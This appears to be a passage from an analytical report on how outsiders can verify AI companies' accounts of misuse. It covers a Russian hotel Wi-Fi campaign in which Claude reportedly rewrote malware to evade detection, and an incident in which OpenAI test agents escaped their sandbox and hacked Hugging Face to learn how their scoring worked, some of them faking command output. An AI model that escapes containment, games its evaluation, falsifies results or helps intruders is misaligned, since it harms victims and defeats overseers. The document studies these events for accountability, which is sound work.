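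The programs' behavior is stronger evidence that the reports match. Anthropic describes password stealers that arrived as fake updates, companion programs with full remote access, and a feature that stopped the victim's machine from receiving new security updates. In Microsoft's report, fake updates also delivered the malware. ChocoShell stole passwords and sign-in tokens and blocked updates to Windows' built-in security program, while CornFlake gave remote access. Many criminals use fake updates, but far fewer would combine all of these methods. ChocoShell may be what Anthropic calls PowerChrome, since it is written in PowerShell and takes passwords from Chrome, but that is a guess from the name.

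Anyone with a copy of CornFlake could test the CloudSyncSvc link by searching the file for that name. A match would almost confirm the link, but a failed search would prove little because the attackers' build tool had options to scramble names and hide text. Anthropic could resolve the question more easily by publishing a hash of CloudSyncSvc or a few lines about how it works.

Microsoft saw that some of the fake pages had instructions for installing an Android app, and suspected that the attackers were targeting Android phones. Anthropic names an Android surveillance program, GiftDrop, and a tool for attacking iPhones, DarkSword.

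### How the attackers got into the Wi-Fi systems

All three companies saw or inferred that someone had changed how hotel networks answered DNS queries, but two of them didn't know how the attackers got in. Capraro and colleagues suspected that the attackers had found gateways with administration pages open to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords, but they couldn't see enough of the individual devices to confirm this. Microsoft was still investigating in August, but it had noticed that many affected networks used similar equipment and management systems. This suggested the attackers might have got into a service that several venues shared.

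Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used compromised administrator credentials to change DNS records. This fits Microsoft's suspicion well, because whoever controls a vendor's systems may control the guest Wi-Fi at many hotels at once. It also fits ReliaQuest's guess about credentials, but not necessarily its guess that gateways were attacked one by one. Both accounts could be true if a vendor managed its customers' gateways through exposed pages with a shared password.

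ReliaQuest saw forged DNS answers even when a laptop sent its query to Google's public DNS server instead of the hotel's. Changing the records on a vendor's DNS server wouldn't cause this, because the query isn't addressed to that server. The gateway has to intercept the query on its way out. Anthropic may have simplified its account, or the attackers may have used the same credentials to reconfigure the gateways too.

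Anthropic also doesn't say how the attackers got the credentials, so a hotel chain can learn only part of what it needs to protect itself. The three vendors could check Anthropic's account of the attacks against their own logs, which should show an administrator signing in from an unfamiliar address and the DNS settings changing soon afterwards. But Anthropic doesn't name the vendors, and Microsoft doesn't name the equipment the hotels had in common. If Microsoft did, readers could at least ask whether the three vendors sell or manage it.

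### Whom the hackers wanted, and who they were

The targets in the table look as if they belong to three different campaigns. ReliaQuest saw traffic to hijacked gateways from companies in many industries and concluded that the attackers were targeting business travellers in general. Anthropic says the attackers were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine.

ReliaQuest and Anthropic probably saw different stages of the campaign. A hijacked gateway redirects every guest. Anthropic says the hackers then combined guest information stolen from hotel management systems with data from the guests' devices to choose whom to pursue. ReliaQuest would have seen the wide first stage, in the logs of whichever companies it had access to, and Anthropic could see the selection. Microsoft's phrase "widespread but targeted" describes both stages. A law firm that finds one of the 12 indicators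 on a laptop should take it seriously, but it shouldn't assume that Russian intelligence had chosen the firm as a target.

ReliaQuest and Microsoft pointed toward different Russian agencies. Capraro and colleagues thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. In April, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) had described how APT28 was hijacking home and small-office routers in a similar way. But Capraro and colleagues did not attribute the hotel attacks to APT28. The servers and domains were new, and these attackers redirected all DNS queries, which seemed a little careless, whereas APT28 had redirected only particular ones.

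Microsoft acknowledged the resemblance but still attributed the campaign to the SVR's group. Its reasons include similar phishing, similar victims, the way the hackers exported email, and approaches to targets through messaging apps. It didn't publish a shared server or file that would let an outsider check the connection.

Anthropic's attribution of the campaign to Midnight Blizzard is only partly independent of Microsoft's. The company writes that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting", and Microsoft's report is the obvious example. Anthropic also has its own evidence, a Russian-speaking operator and a target list that would suit Russian intelligence. That evidence fits military intelligence about as well as the SVR, since both would want Ukrainian drone secrets.

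The evidence is stronger on a separate question, whether GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 are the same people. Anthropic doesn't use the name Storm-2945 in the case study, and says only that Microsoft had described the same method. But both companies say the hackers they tracked also ran a second operation, away from the hotels. The hackers tricked people with device codes, registered their own devices in the victim's organisation and then took its email. Microsoft dates this to February 2026 onwards. Another group could have copied any one of these techniques, but is much less likely to have combined that operation with hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, fake updates and tools named after cloud synchronisation. The two names very probably refer to the same group, or to teams that share tools.

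### From comments in a script to sessions with Claude

Microsoft concluded from the comments in the ChocoShell script that its author "might have leveraged" AI to write it. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The script was fully commented in a consistent style, and the comments explained each choice, including which Microsoft detections the author was trying to avoid.

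That caution is right, because careful programmers also explain their code at length. In its summary, Microsoft makes a much bolder claim, that it observed the group "leveraging AI to support a significant portion of these operations". Comments in one script aren't enough evidence for that. Microsoft may have had other evidence from its own investigation, or it may have relied on Anthropic and OpenAI, which it thanks for their "collaboration and support".

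Anthropic had the sessions, so it could describe the rebuilding agents directly. It also reports that the person in charge of the phishing operation mostly adjusted the instructions Claude Code followed.

Both accounts describe attackers responding to detection. Anthropic says that Claude altered malware in response to detections, and ChocoShell's comments discuss Microsoft's detections and how to avoid them. Microsoft also noticed that the attackers revised CornFlake quickly. This doesn't prove that Claude worked on the malware Microsoft describes, because people who write malware also read detection names and release new versions. If Microsoft gave Anthropic the ChocoShell script, Anthropic could search its logs for sentences from the comments. A match would show that Claude had written or at least handled ChocoShell. Neither company reports such a search, although their cooperation makes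 it quite possible that they did one.

Microsoft doesn't say whether OpenAI's part in the investigation was to find accounts belonging to the group, to rule them out or to help in some other way. If the hackers also used ChatGPT, Anthropic's statement that they used AI "at every point in their operations" would still be true, but Claude's share of the work would be smaller than a reader of Anthropic's report might assume.

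### How many independent reports there are

Besides the three main reports, a quick search finds official notices, security companies' blog posts and news articles such as The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says*. Most of these repeat evidence from other sources, so their number makes the campaign look better confirmed than it is.

ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), an official notice from Thailand, gives the same June start, countries and suspected entry route as ReliaQuest. It adds no evidence about the attacks, but it is dated 27 July, so ReliaQuest's main findings must have been public before Microsoft's report. A dated summary by someone else helps to rule out the possibility that ReliaQuest added them to its web page later.

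Nair and Singh (2026) wrote about the campaign in *CaptiveCrunch*, a report for the security company Zscaler. Their indicator list contains Microsoft's 12 items in the same order, without the dates, followed by three web addresses from Microsoft's search queries. Microsoft describes the FruitStone control page as open to anyone without a password, but then describes its sign-in system and its protection against password guessing. Nair and Singh also call the page "unauthenticated" and leave out the sign-in system. A shared oddity like this usually means that one text was copied from the other.

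Nair and Singh also make Microsoft's claims sound firmer. They write that Microsoft thinks AI helped develop both CornFlake and ChocoShell, partly because of detailed comments in the malware's code, but Microsoft drew that inference only about ChocoShell. CornFlake is a compiled program, and compiling removes comments, so the comments couldn't have come from CornFlake. Zscaler adds a test run of ChocoShell on an isolated machine, where its product flagged the program. This supports Microsoft's description of the file as malware, but it isn't evidence of who wrote it or whether they used AI.

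It is hard to tell how much Microsoft's and Anthropic's findings depend on each other. Each company had its own records, but they worked together before Microsoft published, and Anthropic later cited Microsoft's report. Neither says what it gave the other. Anthropic might have sent Microsoft a server address from a Claude session, or Microsoft might have sent Anthropic an address that led to the account.

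To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a report like Microsoft's is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. That report raises the chance to 90%. A second report of the same quality raises it to about 99% if it uses separate evidence, but leaves it at 90% if it only repeats the first. If the two companies shared some evidence, the chance is somewhere in between, and readers can't work out where unless the companies say what they exchanged.

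Although the two reports don't amount to separate confirmations, cooperation may well have made them more accurate than either company could have managed alone. Anthropic could have told Microsoft if its account telemetry contradicted the theory, and Microsoft could have done the same with its own evidence.

ReliaQuest is the best candidate for an independent source. It published first, included no acknowledgements, and drew on its own observations of redirected laptops. It also suspected a different Russian agency than Microsoft did, which would be strange if it had been working from Microsoft's conclusions.

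Microsoft had read ReliaQuest's report before publishing its own, so it could have copied the shared indicators. The first-seen dates are partial evidence against this. Six of the seven shared indicators have dates before ReliaQuest's publication, and two of those are from April and May, earlier than any activity ReliaQuest mentions, so Microsoft must have had other data on them. It could still have learned of those two from ReliaQuest and then found them in its old logs, but that would also be a useful check, since the logs didn't come from ReliaQuest. The seventh, ms365-device[.]com, is dated 23 July, the day ReliaQuest's report was published, and Microsoft may have taken it from that report.

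| Statement | Companies with evidence of their own | How independent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi | ReliaQuest, Microsoft, Anthropic | ReliaQuest appears separate from the other two |
| The four domains were part of the attacks | ReliaQuest, Microsoft | Mostly separate, except perhaps for ms365-device[.]com |
| Fake updates installed malware | Microsoft, Anthropic | Different records, but the companies cooperated |
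| The hackers belong to Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft, and to some extent Anthropic | Anthropic refers to public reporting |
| They used credentials from Wi-Fi vendors' administrators | Anthropic | One source |
| They used Claude | Anthropic | One source; Microsoft's script gives weak support for AI use in general |

ReliaQuest's report therefore provides substantial support for the first two rows but none for the last. Any of the three vendors could provide a second source for the administrator credentials by publishing the date on which its DNS settings changed and the address from which the administrator's account signed in.

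## Checking evidence that cannot be published

The hotel Wi-Fi vendors could test Anthropic's account because they have their own logs. An AI provider can also let others test its claim without publishing its records, by showing them to another company, a victim, a government or an outside reviewer. Or it can publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence now and release the evidence later, so that readers can check that it hasn't been changed.

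| Method | Who sees the evidence | What they can confirm | What the public takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sharing | Security companies and other AI providers | The same address, file or mailbox appears in their own records | What the provider sent and what the recipients found |
| Notifying victims | Each victim, for its own case | The intrusion happened as described | Use of the model; everything else too, if the victim stays silent |
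| Government advisory | Officials | The intrusion, and often the actor | Secret sources, and that they are separate from the provider's |
| Outside review | Reviewers with access to transcripts | Use of the model and its share of the work | That the provider handed over complete and genuine records |
| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody at first, then everybody | The provider has not changed the record since it published the seal | That the record was true to begin with |

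### Sending indicators to other companies

Suppose the provider in the freight-company case sends the address of the command-and-control server, 198.51.100.200, to a security company that monitors networks for 5,000 clients. The security company searches its clients' logs and finds connections to the server from the freight company and the furniture wholesaler. These logs, which the provider never handled, link the server to two intrusions. But the security company can't tell whether the attacker used a model unless the provider also sends part of the session.

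The public may never hear about the match, because senders usually restrict what recipients can share. Much of the security industry marks these restrictions with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
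| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under TLP:AMBER, the security company could warn the freight company and the wholesaler but couldn't announce that it had found the server. A recipient can ask the sender for permission to share information more widely, so the provider could keep the address at AMBER and still let recipients publish the result of their search. For example, a recipient could write "We found this server in the logs of two clients" without revealing the address or naming the clients.

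Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in each of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report. None of the companies that received its GTG-1002 indicators in 2025 appears to have publicly reported finding anything with them. They may have found nothing, never looked, or lacked permission to speak, and outsiders can't tell which.

AI companies also exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and six take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about model flaws, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

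The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines "threats" in this agreement narrowly, as threats of "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". GTG-50020, who attacked AI companies and stole their keys, fits this definition well. An intruder who pays for an account and uses it against a freight company doesn't obviously fit, although the category for dangerous capabilities includes hacking.

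If members do share such cases, they can make checks that no security company can. The FortiGate attacker split the work between at least two AI providers, and if one of them sent the other the attacker's registration email, the second could search its own accounts for it. But victims and the public are outside the arrangement. The agreement's list of permitted uses for shared information includes building indicators, profiling attackers and improving safeguards, but not publicly confirming a rival's misuse report.

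The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It doesn't say how many intrusions members discussed or whether anyone found a match. The Forum plans to try the exchange with nonmember companies.

Promises to share information are generally hard to check. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made such a promise to the White House as part of a longer list of voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score across the whole list was 53%. A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it published no evidence of what it did. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments,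 which included no way to monitor them.

### Asking the victims

A provider can be much more specific when notifying a victim than in a public report. It could tell the freight company that someone sent a particular web request to its portal at 02:50, and the company could look for the request in its web log. The log existed before the notice arrived, so a match is good evidence.

A victim can also test part of the claim about AI. If the provider sends the victim an unusual line from its copy of inv.py and the victim finds that line in the file on its own disk, either the script passed through the provider's model or the provider got the line from someone else who had the file. An outsider who hears only that "a victim confirmed the attack" doesn't know whether the victim made this comparison or just found the break-in.

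Most victims prefer to say nothing in public, but a provider could ask them for permission to publish a count, for example that it notified 30 organisations and 12 of them found the activity in their own logs. Readers would have to trust the provider's count, but publishing a false one would be risky because any of the 30 could object.

### Government advisories

A government can provide corroboration when it has its own evidence, such as another victim's logs or a server that police have seized. The 2025 alert on Russian military intelligence, for example, listed IP addresses the unit had used to guess passwords the previous summer. An AI provider that suspects the same unit of using its model could compare those addresses with its connection logs and publish the number of matches. The agencies chose the addresses without knowing what was in the provider's logs, so several matches would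 be hard to explain as coincidence unless many people share those addresses.

An advisory that appears after a misuse report is harder to judge. Providers give evidence to the authorities, who may then repeat it in an advisory, much as MITRE's catalogue entry repeated Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Readers can look for indicators that the provider didn't publish, activity that predates the provider's detection, or a statement that the agency examined a victim's network. An advisory with none of these mainly adds the officials' opinion. That opinion may be valuable if they have secret sources, but the public can't tell whether they do.

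CISA, the US agency with the most experience of publishing such advisories, may have a smaller part in AI security. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the new group didn't include CISA, and experts warned that the group could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Those operators are the likely victims, so they hold the logs a government would need for a separate check.

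### The Hugging Face intrusion from both sides

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best-documented case in which both sides described an AI-driven intrusion and outsiders read the AI company's transcripts.

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the company said that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, using an open-weight model on its own machines because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company could tell that agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model powered them.

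Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals. Because the admission went against OpenAI's interests, it is more believable than a claim that flatters the company.

OpenAI then invited outside reviewers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

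| | Hugging Face, from its own logs | Wijk and colleagues, from OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A malicious dataset | A malicious dataset |
| Main activity | Over a weekend | From Saturday 11 July |
| Attacker | A swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) | About 700 agents in separate sandboxes |
| Model | Unknown | About 95% an unreleased OpenAI model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
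| Motive | Not stated | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The first three rows match well. Hugging Face wrote its column before it knew whose agents they were, so it can't have taken these details from OpenAI's announcement. As in other cases, only the AI company's records show the model and the motive.

Hugging Face's later account is more detailed but less independent. Willison (2026) called the technical timeline it released on 28 July "extremely detailed", but OpenAI says it contributed to that document. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face corrected the timeline to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal, a cloud company, but had used an unsecured service that one of Modal's customers ran there. The error would have been much harder to notice if the timeline had not named Modal.

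Hugging Face is also limited in what it can say about its own losses. It found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't mean no data left.

### What the reviewers got

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used to coordinate. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis.

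The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. The reviewers read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

Their method for checking whether they had enough of the record would work in other cases. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, they got 1,196 transcripts, comprising every transcript from the tests that mentioned the message board. They then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible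 for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. If OpenAI had held back the agents behind a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no author in the set.

This test can reveal missing records, but both sets of data came from OpenAI. The reviewers couldn't search its systems and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Forging 1,300 long transcripts that agree with more than a million messages would be very difficult, and the reviewers saw no sign of forgery.

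The reviewers stated several other limits:

- OpenAI defined the period, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had used similar message boards since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after the 13th.
- The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.
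- They couldn't run the unreleased model that did most of the work.
- In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the displayed results of some commands. The fakes that the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed better ones.
- They had too much material to read and delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes and was often too charitable to the agents.

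OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. As a useful protection, the reviewers had negotiated a statement at the top about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI removed no such information except where the text notes it. One such note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model.

Some readers thought these terms were too restrictive. On the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the report should not be called independent, because the reviewers' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted something closer to the powers of America's air-crash investigators. The objection about goodwill is sound, but the reviewers did contradict OpenAI on the motive and published a long list of reasons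 to doubt their own work. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it offers almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

The reviewers also didn't check OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a 37-page post-mortem. According to the report, OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI had said in July that this work covered the models' actions in both companies' networks, so CrowdStrike may be the outsider best placed to compare the two companies' records. Only OpenAI's description of that work is public.

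### Whether a review would work for customers' accounts

OpenAI's own staff had started the agents in the Hugging Face case, so no outside customer's privacy was at stake. OpenAI could show the transcripts to anyone, except for whatever the agents had taken from Hugging Face. Access to the GTG-1002 records is much harder to arrange because they contain a customer's prompts and probably several victims' passwords. Anthropic would need a legal basis for showing them to reviewers, and might need to remove the victims' data first.

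These obstacles look manageable if the reviewers work on the provider's premises and take away only their conclusions. They could then test the parts of a claim that victims can't. For example, to check the statement that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, reviewers could draw 200 actions at random from the logs and decide whether the model or a person started each one. If the model started 170, its share would be 85%, with a margin of error of about five points. The reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as an action, and publishing that definition would answer one of the main criticisms of the figure.

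According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed a regular process for cases in which the models themselves misbehave. AI companies would log these incidents and have outside researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Providers could do the same for the few misuse cases from which they draw large conclusions.

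### Sealing the evidence now and opening it later

A provider may be unable to publish a server's address while police are watching the server. It can still publish a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the evidence secret but prevents the provider from changing it later without being detected. The simplest kind uses the same sort of hash that identifies files.

1. On 1 March, the provider writes a short file: "198.51.100.200, command-and-control server, from session output at 03:15". It adds a long random string.
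2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the whole file and prints the hash in its misuse report.
3. In September, after the arrests, it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the file and compare it with the one from March.

If the two hashes match, the provider had exactly this text in March and hasn't altered it since. Nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash.

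The random string stops people from guessing the address behind the published hash. There are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, and a good graphics card can compute that many hashes within seconds. Without the string, the attacker could try each address in the same sentence until the result matched the published hash. The attacker would then know that the provider had found the server.

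A provider with 500 pieces of evidence can add a different random string to each, hash each result, and publish the 500 hashes. It can then reveal the server's address in September and keep a victim's name secret permanently.

A hash commitment doesn't prove that the record was true. A provider could invent an address, seal it in March and reveal it unchanged in September. It could also leave out records that contradict its claims, or seal three different versions and open only the one that later suits it best. Readers should therefore check how many commitments the provider made and whether it opened all of them. They also need a copy of the hash that someone else saved when it was published, because the provider could change the one on its own website.

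Commitments are most valuable when combined with someone else's evidence. If the freight company's investigators publish 198.51.100.200 in April and the provider then reveals the file it committed to in March, readers can see that the provider didn't copy the address from the investigators' report. In the hotel Wi-Fi case, a commitment made before Microsoft's report of 31 July would have shown the same for any address that Anthropic and Microsoft both listed. It wouldn't have ruled out the companies sharing addresses privately, and they did cooperate.

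The method requires almost no resources, but the provider has to keep the file unchanged. A provider that deletes the file under its normal retention rules can never open the commitment.

### Proposals for a sharing centre

Several American proposals would create a permanent place for exchanging information about AI threats. They are modelled on the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies in one industry, such as banks or hospitals, warn each other about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior CISA official described the project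 as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no date for completing it.

The proposals have different purposes, but none is meant to let the public check a misuse report. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes an AI-ISAC so that AI developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence, but its main concern is secret tampering with models. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre because governments and companies lack a shared picture when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, for instance in biology. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a clearinghouse that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass the important reports to people who can defend against them.

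A centre could still help check the evidence if both sides sent it what they had. The provider would submit the server address from the attacker's session, the freight company would submit the one from its firewall, and the centre's staff would see that they match. The centre could then announce, for example, that three members' logs contained items from the provider's investigation, without naming the members. This would be much better than the provider's word, since the centre would have produced neither record.

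A new AI-ISAC might include the AI companies but few of the organisations their customers attack. Existing centres already include banks, hospitals and power companies, which is a reason to use them, as IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* proposes. IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, has an interest in that proposal, but AI providers could join existing centres without waiting for the US government to act. CISA also already has a voluntary channel, and the playbook it released for its partners (CISA, 2025) covers incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems.

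Companies also want legal protection before they share information. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that a new government-industry council lacks the liability protections of its predecessor. The 2015 information-sharing law provides some of the missing protection, but only as long as Congress keeps extending it.

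According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, a US task force discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. But victims often can't tell that an attack was AI-powered. Hugging Face could, but it had an unusually large swarm to examine and a staff of AI specialists. The freight company would probably report an ordinary intrusion into its file server, or nothing. A centre would learn more if it collected indicators from all serious intrusions and relied on the comparison with providers' records to identify those that involved AI.

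### Rewarding disclosure or requiring it

Providers may also stop publishing. When Anthropic's September 2026 report came out, David Agranovich warned that some press coverage would say Claude had done something bad without mentioning that the public knew about it only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," Agranovich wrote in a post that Martin quotes. Agranovich founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, so he knows how companies make such decisions, but Google would also benefit from kinder coverage.

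The incentive Agranovich describes is real, because a provider that finds and reports 20 hackers looks worse than a rival that never searched. But Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence against the prediction. Security researchers ridiculed its 2025 report for having no indicators, and ten months later it published a longer one with indicators for several cases. That criticism of its evidence may have improved the reports, but criticising a company because hackers misused its product gives it a reason to stay quiet.

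The Hugging Face case supports requiring disclosure. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but the company announced its role only after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. Outsiders cannot know what OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had kept quiet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the incident shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

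The Frontier Model Forum's brief argues against broad compulsory reporting. In the Forum's view, vague definitions would hide serious cases among trivial ones, and companies would interpret the definitions differently, so their numbers wouldn't be comparable. It also argues that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, and that companies would share fewer suspicions with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to comply, but the Hugging Face case gives some support to its point about deadlines. Both companies in that case published early accounts that changed in light of later evidence.

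A duty to report misuse could also discourage providers from looking for it. A provider could reduce its legal risk by employing fewer investigators, which would also lower its misuse figures. Any requirement would therefore have to cover the searching too, for example by making providers state how many accounts they reviewed.

Most of the Forum's objections apply to reports that go to a regulator soon after an incident. They are much weaker against a narrow duty that applies only when a provider chooses to publish a case. The provider would have to say whether it had indicators, why it withheld any, who outside the company had seen them and whether anyone had found a match. This duty would need no deadline or definition of an incident, and it would expose no prompts. But it would not apply to a provider that publishes no cases at all, which is the outcome Agranovich fears.
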